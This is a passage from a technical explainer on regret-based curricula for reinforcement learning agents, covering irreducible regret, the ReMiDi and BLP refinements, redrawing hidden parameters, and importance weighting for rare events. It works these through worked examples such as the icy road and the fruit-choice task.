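Irreducible regret also weakens Abdel Sadek and colleagues' guarantee. A policy within ε of minimax regret can fall short of the best return in use by up to ε + g, instead of ε, where g is the smallest achievable worst-case regret minus the irreducible regret of the true distribution. For the icy road, g is 3.7 − 2.2 = 1.5, which equals the loss just calculated. If the student trains on the T-maze game and is then used only on ordinary mazes, g is 1.0. Since the return in those mazes is at most 0.9, the guarantee does not rule out complete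 failure.

### When levels drop out of the curriculum

The icy road and the T-maze game show different kinds of skew. On the icy road, the teacher changes the odds of a hidden value but still samples both values. In the T-maze game, it also stops sampling a class of levels that the student could have recognized on sight. P and P̄ then no longer share support, and the student gets no practice on the missing levels.

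SAMPLR corrects the probabilities of hidden parameters only on the levels that the curriculum supplies, so it cannot correct for levels that the curriculum leaves out. Beukman and colleagues point out that SAMPLR's assumption of shared support fails when a regret-maximizing teacher puts all its probability on levels with irreducible regret.

The random draws in PLR⊥ do not prevent this. The generator may keep producing ordinary mazes, but the student does not update its policy on them, and T-mazes with higher regret replace them in the buffer. The staleness term revisits only levels still in the buffer.

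One safeguard is to reward the teacher for variety. In *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) add an entropy term with coefficient α to the teacher's payoff, partly to keep the teacher from sampling only the highest-scoring level. For fixed scores, the teacher's best response is to weight each level in proportion to exp(score/α). If α = 0.1 and the score is exact regret, an ordinary maze that the student cannot solve at all gets 37% of the weight of a T-maze. Once the student's regret on that maze has fallen from 0.9 to 0.5, the maze gets 0.7% of the T-maze's weight. The teacher can still sample it, but the student loses most of its practice there while still failing more than half the time. Beukman and colleagues likewise expect stronger entropy regularization to help without removing the inefficiency.

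Another safeguard is to also train on some unfiltered random levels. Monette and colleagues report that replay methods tend to work best this way in practice, although it gives up the equilibrium guarantee that PLR⊥ gets by blocking updates on those levels.

### Experiments with exact regret

Beukman and colleagues tested the prediction in environments where they could compute regret exactly or nearly so, so estimation error could not explain the results. Their smallest test had six one-step levels, each with two actions. When each level had its own observation, the regret-maximizing teacher brought the student to zero regret on all six. They then grouped the levels into pairs that shared an observation. In one pair the rewards were ±1 and the correct actions were opposite, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret was 1.0. In each of the other two pairs, a suitable mix of actions could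 lower it to 0.175. The teacher soon sampled only the ±1 pair, and regret on the others stayed above what was achievable.

The larger tests used PLR⊥ with ten training runs per method. The generator produced levels with irreducible regret half the time and useful levels the other half.

In the T-maze test, the useful levels were grid mazes with 25 randomly placed walls, and the student saw a 5 × 5 window. PLR⊥ ended up replaying almost nothing but T-mazes, and its students did badly on a standard set of unseen mazes. Each T-maze counted as a distinct level because its boundaries had small random differences, so the buffer could fill with thousands of versions of the same problem.

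In the blindfold test, the teacher could replace everything the student saw with zeros. PLR⊥ trained almost entirely on blindfolded levels. Its students still solved many of the test mazes when they could see, so losing the useful levels was less damaging here. Beukman and colleagues link this result to earlier work in which blind navigation agents built maps in memory.

In the lever test, the student pulls one of 64 levers, only one of which is correct. In half the generated levels, the student can see which lever is correct, and the reward is 1 for pulling it and −1 for pulling any other. In the other half, this information is hidden, and the rewards are 10 and −10. Guessing on a hidden level has a regret of 19.7, while the worst possible regret on a visible level is 2. PLR⊥ trained almost exclusively on hidden levels and learned to guess, which succeeds about 1.6% of the time. It failed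 on visible levels, even though they show the answer. ReMiDi, the alternative method that Beukman and colleagues propose, solved every visible level and did as well as PLR⊥ on the hidden ones.

Even without the tenfold reward, the minimax regret rule would require little more of the student. Guessing among hidden levers would have a regret of 1.97, so the student could satisfy the rule by finding the visible lever one time in 64, which is no better than chance.

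The last test used four simulated robots in the physics simulator Brax. In type A levels, the robot had to walk forward while the level rescaled its motor commands. In type B levels, it had to guess the correct sign for one component of its action, for a reward of 10,000 or −10,000. The table gives the mean and standard deviation, over ten runs, of the return on ordinary walking after training. The minimax-return teacher searches for levels with low return instead of high regret.

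| Method | Ant | Half-Cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLR⊥ | −50 ± 2 | −19 ± 14 | 67 ± 19 | 126 ± 68 |
| Minimax return | −49 ± 4 | −16 ± 3 | 86 ± 15 | 148 ± 67 |
| ReMiDi | 257 ± 35 | 321 ± 16 | 193 ± 2 | 344 ± 21 |

Beukman and colleagues designed all these environments to contain high irreducible regret, and in Brax the guessing reward is far larger than anything a robot can earn by walking. The results confirm the mechanism but provide little evidence of how often it arises in environments that people build for other purposes.

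### Refining minimax regret

Beukman and colleagues' remedy, an objective called Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret (BLP), keeps the minimax regret solution where it applies and uses the remaining freedom to improve everything else.

The first round is the ordinary game. In the T-maze example, it ends with a student that guesses at the junction and a teacher that samples only T-mazes. The second round removes T-mazes from the teacher's options and fixes the student's behaviour after every history that could have occurred in them, so the student can change its behaviour only after other histories. The teacher now gets the most regret from ordinary mazes, and the student learns to solve them. If a maze begins with a view identical to a T-maze corridor, the student must act as it did in the first round until the views diverge. Further rounds repeat the procedure until the teacher has sampled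 every level.

Three theorems describe the result at equilibrium:

- A new round leaves the student's regret unchanged on all levels from earlier rounds, and does not raise its worst-case regret on the rest.
- The final policy therefore still satisfies the original minimax regret rule, while its worst case on the remaining levels can only improve from round to round.
- After every history that can occur under the final policy, it acts like a perfect Bayesian policy. Such a policy is optimal for some belief about which level it is in, and it updates that belief by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies.

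The second theorem does not guarantee the lowest possible worst case on the remaining levels, because the behaviour fixed in earlier rounds may prevent it.

The third does not cure curriculum-induced covariate shift, because the beliefs in its proof come from the teachers' distributions rather than the true distribution P̄. For each history, the prior is the teacher's distribution in the earliest round in which that history can occur. On the icy road, a BLP student acts as if 8.3% of roads were icy, whether the true figure is 5% or 30%. BLP restores the missing levels but leaves the odds of hidden parameters wrong. SAMPLR is meant to correct those odds, but it needs the levels to be present.

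ReMiDi, short for Refining Minimax Regret Distributions, approximates this procedure with a series of PLR⊥ buffers:

1. Run PLR⊥ as usual for a fixed number of iterations (1,000 in the maze tests), and assume that it has come close enough to equilibrium.
2. Set its buffer aside and start an empty one.
3. For each new candidate level, replay the student's actions on every level in the earlier buffers and compare the observations. Reject the candidate if its whole episode matches one of them. Otherwise let it compete for a place on its regret as usual.
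4. Train on the new buffer, but update the policy only on the parts of an episode that the student could distinguish from all earlier levels.
5. Repeat until the chosen number of buffers is used up. The maze tests had four buffers of 256 levels each, where ordinary PLR⊥ had one buffer of 4,000.

The most demanding requirement, in step 3, is determining whether a given history could have occurred in a given set of levels. If the environment is deterministic, replaying the actions gives an exact answer. If it has chance events, the designer can make the random seed part of the level, or train a model to estimate how probable a history is under each earlier buffer and set a cut-off. A noisy sensor makes the second option less useful. If a thermometer sometimes reads "cold" on dry roads and "warm" on icy ones, neither reading rules out either road, so ReMiDi can't use the readings to separate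 the levels.

The full theory could need as many rounds as there are levels, and each round must run to an equilibrium that training may not reach. The theory also keeps a separate policy for each round, but the implementation updates a single network, so later training may disturb earlier behaviour. Beukman and colleagues suggest occasionally returning to the old buffers to prevent this.

### Why the rule cannot start afresh at every history

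A simpler remedy would be to reapply minimax regret after each new observation, considering only the levels that are still possible. Beukman and colleagues rule this out with an example involving a bet.

There are two levels, A and B. The student makes one forced move, sees a signal of which level it is in that is correct 99% of the time, and must then bet $100 on the level. At the start, the best plan is to follow the signal, which earns an average of 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 100 = $98 in either level. A policy made for one level would earn $100 there, so the regret in each level is $2.

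Now suppose the student reapplies the rule after seeing the signal for A, when both levels are still possible. Betting on A has a regret of 0 in level A and 200 in level B, and betting on B has the reverse. Tossing a coin to choose the bet minimizes the larger regret, giving a regret of 100 in each level. The same is true after the signal for B, so the student always tosses a coin, earns nothing on average, and has a regret of 100 instead of 2.

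Solving for minimax regret again after the signal arrives discards the evidence in that signal. Minimax regret uses no prior probabilities that the signal could update, so a level that made the signal improbable counts as much as one that made it nearly certain. When the student plans from the start, either of the two signals could still come, and it can hedge by following whichever does.

The same problem arises outside curricula. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) cites a result by Epstein and Le Breton that essentially any decision rule other than maximizing expected utility can recommend a plan and later recommend abandoning it. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015) notes a complication specific to regret, which depends on the menu of options being compared. Some options expire over time, and the recommended choice can change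 depending on whether the comparison still includes them.

BLP avoids the inconsistency by measuring regret over the whole episode and changing behaviour only after histories that could not have occurred in earlier rounds.

### Scores that stand in for regret

Exact regret can readily lead to stagnation, but Beukman and colleagues acknowledge that this is not widespread in the field's standard benchmarks. In many of them, one policy can do well on every level, which leaves no irreducible regret. They add that the problem is milder when the teacher measures regret inaccurately, as current methods do.

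*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tested how well the two scores that PLR⊥ commonly uses track regret in JaxNav, a simulator in which a robot navigates to a goal using laser range readings. The test used 2,500 levels, spread evenly from those a trained agent never solved to those it always solved. True regret on a solvable level should fall as the agent's success rate rises, but both scores increased. Their correlations with success rate were 0.61 for maximum Monte Carlo and 0.51 for positive value loss. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that inaccurate value estimates are the cause, because the robot's limited view makes its return hard to predict.

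The comparison with exact scores supports this explanation, because regret worked well as a guide when every level was solvable. When the teacher was given only solvable levels and ranked them by failure rate, which tracks regret closely in this setting, its students were as robust as those trained with the best method in the paper.

Mead and colleagues use the scores' formulas to explain the bias. Positive value loss is high when the student does better than it expected, and maximum Monte Carlo can be high only if the student has done well on the level at least once. Neither happens often on the hardest levels. Mead and colleagues' own score, maximized negative advantage, is instead high when the student does worse than it expected.

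Hidden parameters make these differences a matter of direction. Take a student that always drives fast and has trained with 5% ice. It cannot see the ice, so it expects a return of 7.5 on every road. A one-step version of each score then gives:

| | Dry road | Icy road |
|---|---|---|
| True regret | 0 | 44 |
| Positive value loss | 2.5 | 0 |
| Maximum Monte Carlo | 2.5 | −3.5 |
| Maximized negative advantage | 0 | 47.5 |

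The third row covers the case where the student once happened to drive slowly on that icy road. Both standard scores then rank the roads in the wrong order. A student that expected some risk of ice does better than it expected on a dry road, and the scores count the difference as room for improvement. A curriculum that follows them will contain too little ice, whereas exact regret would add more. PLR⊥ produced too little ice in Jiang and colleagues' driving simulator. A designer therefore needs to know which score the teacher uses before predicting the direction in which the curriculum will be skewed.

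These scores also depend on what information the value estimate uses. Many training systems give the critic, the network that estimates value during training, information that the acting network lacks. If the critic's input included the location of the ice, it would estimate a value of 10 on the dry road and −40 on the icy one. Positive value loss would then be zero on both roads. Maximum Monte Carlo would be 0 on the dry road and 44 on the icy one, the same as true regret.

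Rutherford and colleagues propose replacing regret estimates with a level's learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the student's success rate on that level. The score is zero for levels the student always or never solves and peaks at 0.25 when p = 1/2. Their method, Sampling for Learnability, outperformed the regret-based methods in JaxNav and was more robust on worst-case levels in the standard grid mazes. They restrict the method to deterministic tasks that end in success or failure.

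However, learnability only protects against hidden parameters when guessing nearly always fails. A student that guesses at the T-junction succeeds half the time, so every T-maze has the highest possible learnability throughout training and looks promising despite its irreducible regret. With 64 hidden levers, the success rate is 1/64 and learnability is only 0.015, so a teacher using this score would correctly skip those levels. By default, Sampling for Learnability also draws half of its training levels at random, which keeps ordinary mazes in the curriculum.

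*Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) compared the scores on simulated four-legged robots and found that neither was better on every robot. The acting network could not see the terrain, but the critic could. With the same replay buffer, the Barkour robot's success rate on unfamiliar terrain was 45.2% with learnability and 37.0% with positive value loss. On another robot, W01-TEK, the scores were compared within a method that also edits stored levels, and positive value loss did better on random terrain, by 91.2% to 83.8%.

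### High priority without learning

Beukman and colleagues expect stagnation to matter more as regret estimates improve and environments grow more complex. In *Training Stability Under Adaptive Curricula* (November 2026), Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues found what looks like this stagnation. They ran Prioritized Level Replay in Kinetix, a large family of randomly generated physics puzzles, using three puzzle sizes. Positive value loss stayed high on the medium puzzles and especially the large ones, so the levels kept their priority for replay. On the large puzzles, the student's success rate and the learnability of the replayed levels were both low.

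Obando-Ceron and colleagues note the resemblance to regret stagnation but say they have not established irreducible regret in Kinetix. They investigate a different explanation, that the student was losing its ability to learn. Over two billion steps, its network weights grew, its internal representations became less varied, and its value estimates got worse at ranking good outcomes above bad ones. Since positive value loss depends on those estimates, the student's deterioration alone can keep a level's priority high.

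To test this, they limited the size of the weights and changed how the network predicts value, but kept the curriculum rule the same. Success rates and returns rose at all three puzzle sizes, and positive value loss fell. Some of the apparent stagnation therefore came from the student. Learnability hardly changed on small puzzles, rose on medium ones and fell late in training on large ones. The experiment does not show whether irreducible regret accounts for any of the remaining stagnation.

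A designer who sees the same pattern can test for irreducible regret. Take a group of levels that keep a high priority and look alike to the student, and train two copies of the student on them, giving only one the hidden parameters as extra input. If the informed copy improves and the other does not, the regret comes from what the student cannot see, and more training on those levels will not remove it. If neither improves, the network or its training may be at fault. If both improve, the original student could still have learned from these levels, but something else in its training prevented it.

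## Correcting by redrawing hidden parameters from the true distribution

A teacher can give the student wrong odds for a hidden parameter only by influencing how often each value appears. The simplest correction is to let the teacher control only what the student can see and have the simulator draw the hidden parameters from the true distribution P̄. Jiang and colleagues call this naive grounding. It requires a designer who knows P̄ for the hidden parameters and a simulator that can set them separately from the rest of the level.

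### The procedure

1. Split the free parameters into visible ones, such as the shape of the track, and hidden ones, such as the position of the ice.
2. Let the teacher choose, score and store only the visible ones.
3. Each time the student plays a level, including a replayed one, draw new hidden values from P̄ and keep them for the whole episode.
4. Train the student and update the level's score as usual.

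Step 3 changes PLR⊥, which normally stores whole levels in its buffer and would therefore replay high-scoring combinations of track and ice more often than others. Many simulators build a level from a single random seed, so the designer may need one seed for the visible features and another for the hidden parameters. The teacher then stores only the seed for the visible features.

A track's score also becomes noisier, because it comes from one episode with one random draw of ice and may be very different on the next visit. Averaging several episodes per track reduces the noise but takes more simulation time.

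If hidden and visible features are correlated in the real world, the simulator should draw the hidden values θ′ from P̄(θ′ | v), their true distribution given the visible values v. Suppose a quarter of roads are in the mountains, where 14% are icy, and the rest are in the lowlands, where 2% are icy. The overall rate is 5%. A simulator that applied 5% everywhere would teach the car to drive fast in the mountains, because 5% is below 8.3%, the rate above which driving slowly earns more. But at the true mountain rate of 14%, with the returns used earlier for the icy road, driving fast earns 3.0 on average and driving slowly earns 5.7.

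### Why the odds come out right

After a history τ on a level with visible features v, the probability that the hidden parameters have the value θ′ is

P(θ′ | τ, v) ∝ P̄(θ′ | v) · P(τ | v, θ′)

The teacher affects only P(v), how often it picks these visible features. P(v) is the same for every θ′, so it cancels. The first factor on the right comes from the true distribution and the second from the physics of the simulator, so a given history implies the same odds of ice in training as in the real world. The history affects the next state and reward only through these odds, the physics and the action, so their distribution also matches the true one. A policy that is optimal under naive grounding is therefore optimal for the true distribution of the hidden parameters.

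The argument depends on the student being able to see v by the time v affects the best action. A student in the first room of a building may not know how many rooms follow, and a curriculum that favours large buildings will make it expect too many. This does no harm if the best action is to open the next door however many rooms remain. If the best action depended on the number of rooms, that number would count as hidden at that moment, and the simulator would have to draw it from P̄ too.

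### The fruit experiment

Jiang and colleagues tested naive grounding in Stochastic Fruit Choice, a task they built with MiniHack, a library for making small environments in the dungeon game NetHack. The student walks through up to eight rooms, the last of which contains an apple and a banana. Only one fruit is correct, and the student cannot see which. The apple is correct with probability q. Eating the correct fruit earns a reward of 3 if it is the apple and 10 if it is the banana. Eating the wrong fruit earns nothing, and eating either one ends the episode.

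The fruit is hard to reach. The doors between rooms are locked, and the student has to learn to kick them, sometimes repeatedly, until they open. Kicking a wall by mistake reduces health, and too many such kicks kill the student. The episode also ends after 250 steps. Starting with few rooms makes this much easier to learn. The student therefore benefits from a curriculum over the number of rooms but not from one over the correct fruit, since the doors work the same way whichever fruit is correct.

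In the main experiment q was 0.7. Always eating the apple then earns 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 on average, and always eating the banana earns 0.3 × 10 = 3.0. The banana is the better choice although it is usually the wrong fruit. Jiang and colleagues trained three kinds of student for 200 million steps, with ten runs each:

- Domain randomization drew every level from the true distribution. Its students levelled off at a mean return of about 1.0.
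- PLR⊥ chose the rooms and the correct fruit together, and its students did worst of the three. The share of training levels in which the apple was correct swung widely, so the better fruit kept changing.
- PLR⊥ with naive grounding held that share at 0.7 while the number of rooms grew during training. Its students solved test levels with more rooms than the others could, and they learned to eat the banana whenever they completed a level.

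Eating the wrong fruit cannot explain most of the difference. A student that always reached the last room would earn 2.1 even if it ate only apples. A student with a mean return of 1.0 therefore ate no fruit in at least half of its test episodes, and PLR⊥ students did worse than that. The ungrounded students mainly lacked the skill of getting through the rooms. For PLR⊥, the swings may have caused this. Whenever the better fruit changed, a student that had just learned to eat the other one would have earned less for reaching the last room, so it would have had less reason to open doors. Domain randomization had the right odds but no curriculum to help with exploration.

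Calculating exact regret shows why the curriculum over rooms can still work under naive grounding. On a layout the student cannot solve, its average regret is 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 10 = 5.1. On a layout it has mastered, a student that eats the banana still has an average regret of 2.1, from the levels where the apple was correct. The teacher selects for higher regret, so it moves on from mastered layouts to harder ones.

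This ordering may not hold in other tasks. In the T-maze game, drawing the goal's side at random still leaves more regret on T-mazes than on ordinary mazes, so the teacher still samples only T-mazes. Naive grounding corrects the probabilities of hidden values, but it does not bring back visibly different kinds of levels that the teacher has dropped.

### What equilibrium would predict

For a student that always reaches the fruit, we can calculate how much harm an ungrounded teacher would do at the minimax regret equilibrium. If the student eats the apple with probability a, its regret is 3(1 − a) when the apple is correct and 10a when the banana is correct. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, which gives a = 3/13, or about 23%. The teacher has to give both fruits the same expected reward, or the student would always eat the better one. If the apple is correct with probability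 q, this requires 3q = 10(1 − q), so q = 10/13, or about 77%.

When the true value is q = 0.7, this student earns

(3/13) × 2.1 + (10/13) × 3.0 ≈ 2.79

and always eating the banana earns 3.0. For any true q below 10/13, the loss is (3/13)(10 − 13q). The last column of the table gives the factor by which a curriculum would have to multiply the odds of an apple level before the apple became the better choice.

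| True q | Return from always eating the banana | Return at equilibrium | Loss | Factor needed to favour the apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.0 | 2.79 | 0.21 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 4.19 | 0.81 | 3.3 |
| 0.3 | 7.0 | 5.59 | 1.41 | 7.8 |

The equilibrium loss grows as q falls, because the student eats the same share of apples while each apple loses it more reward. But in additional experiments by Jiang and colleagues with q at 0.5 and 0.3, the harm from PLR⊥, and with it the benefit of naive grounding, shrank as q moved away from 10/13.

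### Why training did not behave like the equilibrium

At equilibrium, the teacher and student have both stopped changing. During training, however, a teacher that measures regret exactly can keep switching between apple and banana levels, as on the icy road. It gets a regret of 3 from an apple level while the student eats bananas, and 10 from a banana level once the student has switched to apples.

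Such cycles are common in games of this form. *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with Optimal No-Regret Learning* (Muthukumar, Phade and Sahai, 2020) studies repeated games in which two players each have two actions and the only equilibrium requires both to randomize. The fruit game is one of these, since the student gains by matching the correct fruit and the teacher gains from a mismatch. Older results show that when both players of a zero-sum game use standard learning rules, their average play over time approaches the equilibrium. Muthukumar and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of these rules, the players' current strategies cannot settle there. Chance alone is enough to prevent it, because both actions are equally good at the equilibrium, so a random run of apple levels makes the apple look better and the player moves away. The proof does not cover a neural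 network trained against PLR⊥, so the theorem does not predict the swings, though it makes them unsurprising.

A designer deploys the student as it is when training stops. If the student cycles, it may then be eating almost only bananas, for a return of 3.0, or almost only apples, for a return of 2.1. The average over many runs could still equal the equilibrium return of 2.79, because the return changes in proportion to the share of apples. Swings around the equilibrium would therefore make the results less reliable without changing their average, so they cannot by themselves explain why the harm shrank at lower q.

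Jiang and colleagues' explanation depends on how easily the curriculum can change which fruit is better. When q is 0.7, a small excess of apple levels is enough. When q is 0.3, the curriculum has to multiply the odds of an apple level almost eightfold. PLR⊥ can only replay levels that the generator has already drawn, and the generator draws them at the true rate, so a large excess is harder to reach and sustain. The student is then pushed towards the apple less often. For this explanation to hold, the lower frequency of mistakes has to outweigh the larger loss from each one, since eating the apple instead of the banana reduces reward by an average of 0.9 at q = 0.7 and 6.1 at q = 0.3.

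The experiment scored levels by positive value loss rather than exact regret, and this score can reverse the order of regret here, as it does on the icy road. For a student that eats bananas, a one-step version of the score is positive on banana levels and zero on apple levels. The measured swings show that the curriculum was unstable, but pursuing regret may not be the only cause.

Grounding would still be needed with a more stable algorithm. Monette and colleagues' method rewards the teacher for variety and adjusts its probabilities by gradient steps, with a much larger step size for the teacher than for the student. They prove that the method converges to a point where neither side can gain much from a small change, although the version they use in practice relaxes some of the proof's assumptions. In a fruit game with one level per fruit and a small reward for variety, the swings would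 stop, but the equilibrium share of apple levels is still 10/13, so the student would settle on the wrong odds.

### When redrawing is enough, and what it costs

Naive grounding has no disadvantage when the hidden parameter affects only the final reward. In the fruit task, everything before the last bite looks the same whichever fruit is correct, so a teacher could not teach additional skills by controlling which fruit is correct. In this case SAMPLR, which trains on fictitious transitions, reduces to naive grounding.

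Ice is different because it changes what happens during the drive. A car that hits ice has to recover from the skid and adjust its speed for the rest of the track, and the student can learn to do this only by driving on ice. Under naive grounding, ice is as rare in training as in the real world. If 5% of episodes are icy, the student needs about 20,000 episodes to collect 1,000 icy ones. If 1% are icy, it needs about 100,000, and a batch of 32 episodes has a 72% chance of containing no ice.

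*"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) describes how rarity affects learning. A neural network learns by following a gradient, which estimates how each weight should change and is averaged over a batch of experience. Suppose that only a fraction ρ of the experience is informative on average and the rest adds only noise. If individual gradients are equally large in both groups, averaging over all the experience gives an estimate with at least 1/ρ times the variance of an estimate that counts only the informative part. This factor is 20 for ρ = 5% and a million for one event in a million. The result applies to learning to handle the hazard, not to learning to drive in general, because ordinary driving also teaches a car a good deal. Liu and Feng add that the informative part includes near misses as well as crashes, because the student has to learn what separates them.

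Rare levels also contribute little to the average return that training maximizes. If 1% of roads are icy, a car can be within 0.1 of the best average return and still fall 10 short on every icy road.

A designer can recover some practice on the hazard without distorting the odds, but only if visible features correlate with it. In the mountain and lowland example, a teacher that picked only mountain roads would raise the share of icy episodes from 5% to 14%. The car can see that it is in the mountains, and 14% is the true rate there, so it learns nothing false. The teacher would still need to include enough lowland roads for the car to learn to drive on them.

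### How to detect missing practice

The easiest check is to count how often the student meets the hazard in training. Jiang and colleagues did this in their driving task by recording the fraction of visited track tiles that had ice. The count should leave out the episodes that PLR⊥ uses only to find levels, because the student does not learn from them.

The designer can also set the hidden parameter by hand and test the student at each value, including values that are rare in use. For hazards that the designer has not thought of, Rutherford and colleagues offer a test based on conditional value at risk, a measure of the average outcome in the worst few per cent of cases. They draw 10,000 random solvable levels, play ten episodes on each, and select the α% on which the student did worst. They then replay those levels and report the new success rate, because the student will have done badly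 on some of them only by chance. To use this test for ice, the simulator has to keep the ice in the same place each time it repeats a level. If 1% of levels are icy, the sample will contain about 100 of them, enough to make up most of the worst 1% if the student cannot handle ice. If a hazard occurs once in 100,000 levels, about nine in ten samples of 10,000 levels will contain no example, and the designer has to insert it by hand.

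A student can score low on icy roads because it lacks practice on ice or because it made a sensible bet that the road was clear. At a true ice rate of 5%, a car without a thermometer should drive fast, even though it will do badly when it meets ice. To tell the two causes apart, the designer can train a second student only on icy roads and start both from the same point, just after the first skid. By then both students have evidence of ice, so their different expectations matter less. If the second student recovers much better, the first needed more practice on ice. If they do equally well, the first student's low score came from the speed it chose before it could know about the ice, and that speed was correct at the true ice rate.

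## Correcting by reweighting episodes or steering the curriculum to a target

With redrawn hidden parameters, the teacher no longer controls how often the road is icy, so the car practises on ice only as often as it will encounter ice in use. Two other corrections leave the teacher some control. A designer can let the curriculum over-sample ice but give each icy episode less weight in the policy update. Alternatively, the curriculum can start with whichever distribution makes learning easiest and move to the true one by the end of training.

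### Weighting episodes by their true frequency

Importance weighting multiplies each episode's contribution to the policy update by

w(θ) = P̄(θ) / P(θ)

If 5% of real roads and 50% of training roads are icy, an icy episode has a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 and a dry one has a weight of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9.

If g(θ) is the average gradient of the return on level θ, the average weighted gradient over the curriculum is

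Σ_θ P(θ) · [P̄(θ)/P(θ)] · g(θ) = Σ_θ P̄(θ) · g(θ)

P(θ) cancels, which leaves the expected gradient under the true distribution.

In the icy-road example, where the car has no thermometer, let x be the probability that it drives fast. Raising x changes the expected return at a rate of 10 − 6 = 4 on a dry road and −40 − 4 = −44 on an icy one. The unweighted average over the curriculum is −20, so the car learns to drive slowly. The weighted average is 0.5 × 1.9 × 4 + 0.5 × 0.1 × (−44) = 1.6, which equals the average at the true ice rate, so the car learns to drive fast. If the algorithm uses a critic's value estimates in place of later rewards, the critic's updates need the same weights, or its estimates will reflect the curriculum's ice rate.

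Weighting by the whole level also cancels the curriculum over visible features, such as track shape. To keep that part of the curriculum, a designer can instead weight by the ratio for the hidden values given the visible ones, P̄(θ′ | v)/P(θ′ | v), which corrects the same odds as redrawing does.

### Why a replay buffer makes the weights hard to compute

The designer must know both P̄ and P for every training level, or at least their ratio. The two distributions must also share support, since a level that never appears in training provides no episodes to weight.

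P is easy to state when the teacher samples from a formula, such as one that puts ice on half of all roads. PLR⊥ has a formula for how it replays the levels in its buffer, but not for which levels the buffer contains. The buffer's contents depend on earlier random draws, the scores of competing levels and the student's policy when it played them. A level outside the buffer currently has zero probability of being replayed, however common it is in the real world.

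With a single yes-or-no parameter, the designer can compute weights for groups of levels. The replay probabilities of all icy levels in the buffer add up to the current share of icy episodes, and the weight for icy episodes is 0.05 divided by that share. The designer has to update the sum whenever the buffer changes.

Grouping becomes impractical as the number of hidden values grows. A track with ten sections, each icy or dry, has 1,024 patterns of ice. A buffer of 4,000 levels would average about four tracks per pattern, even before the designer separates winding tracks from straight ones.

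### How much noise the weights add

Unequal weights make an average noisier, because a few episodes count for most of it. The usual measure is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², the number of equally weighted episodes that would give roughly the same precision. For the icy road, its expected share of the episodes is

1 / (0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 1.9²) = 1/1.81 ≈ 55%

With ten independent road sections, the weights multiply and the share falls to 0.55¹⁰, or about 0.3%, so a thousand training episodes are about as informative as three real drives. Completely dry tracks make up 60% of real drives but only one in 1,024 training episodes, so each has a weight of 613. A batch of 400 episodes has a 68% chance of containing no completely dry tracks. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the same exponential growth in variance when algorithms multiply weights over successive actions.

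Effective sample size doesn't account for how much the gradient differs between levels, so it can make weighting look worse than it is. On the single-section road, the gradient is 11 times as large on ice as on a dry surface. The variance in the gradient from the random choice of road is 109 when ice appears at the true rate, and 36 when ice appears half the time and the episodes are weighted. Over-sampling ice therefore makes learning less noisy here, even though the effective sample size is 55%.

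The sampling distribution that minimizes variance gives each level a probability proportional to P̄(θ) · |g(θ)|. In this example, it puts ice on 37% of roads. *Behaviour Policy Optimization* (2025) applies the same principle to actions, choosing a data-collection policy that lowers the variance of return estimates for another policy.

### Clipping and other ways to reduce the noise

A common remedy for extreme weights is to clip them to a fixed range. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) uses 1/5 to 5. Clipping makes training steadier but brings back part of the shift that the weights were meant to remove. On the icy road, these limits would raise the weight of an icy episode from 0.1 to 0.2 and leave the dry weight at 1.9. The student would then learn as if the ice rate were 0.1/(0.1 + 0.95) = 9.5%, and would drive slowly because that is above the flipping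 point of 8.3%. On the ten-section track, the same limits would make the student learn as if 37% of sections were icy.

Mixing in episodes from the true distribution can limit the weights without this bias. *Trajectory-Based Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reuses data from many earlier policies and divides by the average of all their sampling distributions. The idea carries over to levels. If one episode in five comes from P̄ and the rest from the curriculum, the weight for every episode is

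w(θ) = P̄(θ) / [0.2 · P̄(θ) + 0.8 · P(θ)]

This weight can never exceed 5. On the ten-section track, mixing in draws from the true distribution raises the effective sample size from 0.3% to 22% of the episodes. However, most of the information then comes from those draws, and a track with three or more icy sections has a weight of 0.11 or less.

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, combined several other techniques. They reweight ordinary episodes to estimate an agent's return when an attacker tampers with its observations, but most of the techniques could also be used for levels:

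- Per-decision weights multiply each reward only by the ratios up to that point. A reward in the third road section would need three ratios instead of ten, for an effective sample size of 17%.
- Self-normalized weights divide by the sum of the weights in the batch. This lowers the variance but adds a bias, which disappears as the batch grows.
- Short windows of an episode keep the number of multiplied ratios small.
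- A gradual schedule starts with a small mismatch between the two distributions and widens it as training proceeds.

In temporal-difference learning, the variance of the updates also depends on where the weight is applied. Graves and Ghiassian (2022), in *Importance Sampling Placement in Off-Policy Temporal-Difference Algorithms*, showed that weighting the whole error gives lower variance than weighting only the target, which is the reward plus the discounted next prediction. Suppose the prediction and the target are both 10, so the error is zero. Weighting only the target by 0.1 or 1.9 produces errors of −9 and +9, which cancel on average but still change the prediction at each update. Weighting the whole error by either value keeps it at zero.

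### Rare events in simulators

Researchers used weights when over-sampling rare events before anyone named curriculum-induced covariate shift. *OFFER* (Ciosek and Whiteson, 2017) trains a policy and a sampling distribution together. After each episode, it updates the policy with the weighted gradient, then adjusts the simulator's settings to reduce the variance of that gradient. It therefore samples events that matter for learning more often, whereas a regret-based teacher selects levels on which the student falls short.

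One of their tests used mountain car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. In 1% of episodes, the landscape moved to the right and all penalties were 1,000 times as large. In one version, the policy could not observe this change, much as a driver may not see black ice. OFFER raised the share of rare episodes to about 90% and did much better than a standard policy gradient method. On normal episodes, it started more slowly but soon caught up.

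The formula for the least noisy distribution gives almost the same share of rare episodes. If gradients are proportional to penalties and otherwise equal, the best share is 0.01 × 1,000/(0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99), or 91%. At a 90% share, the effective sample size is only about 10% of the number of episodes sampled, but the method still learns faster because the rare episodes account for most of the expected penalty.

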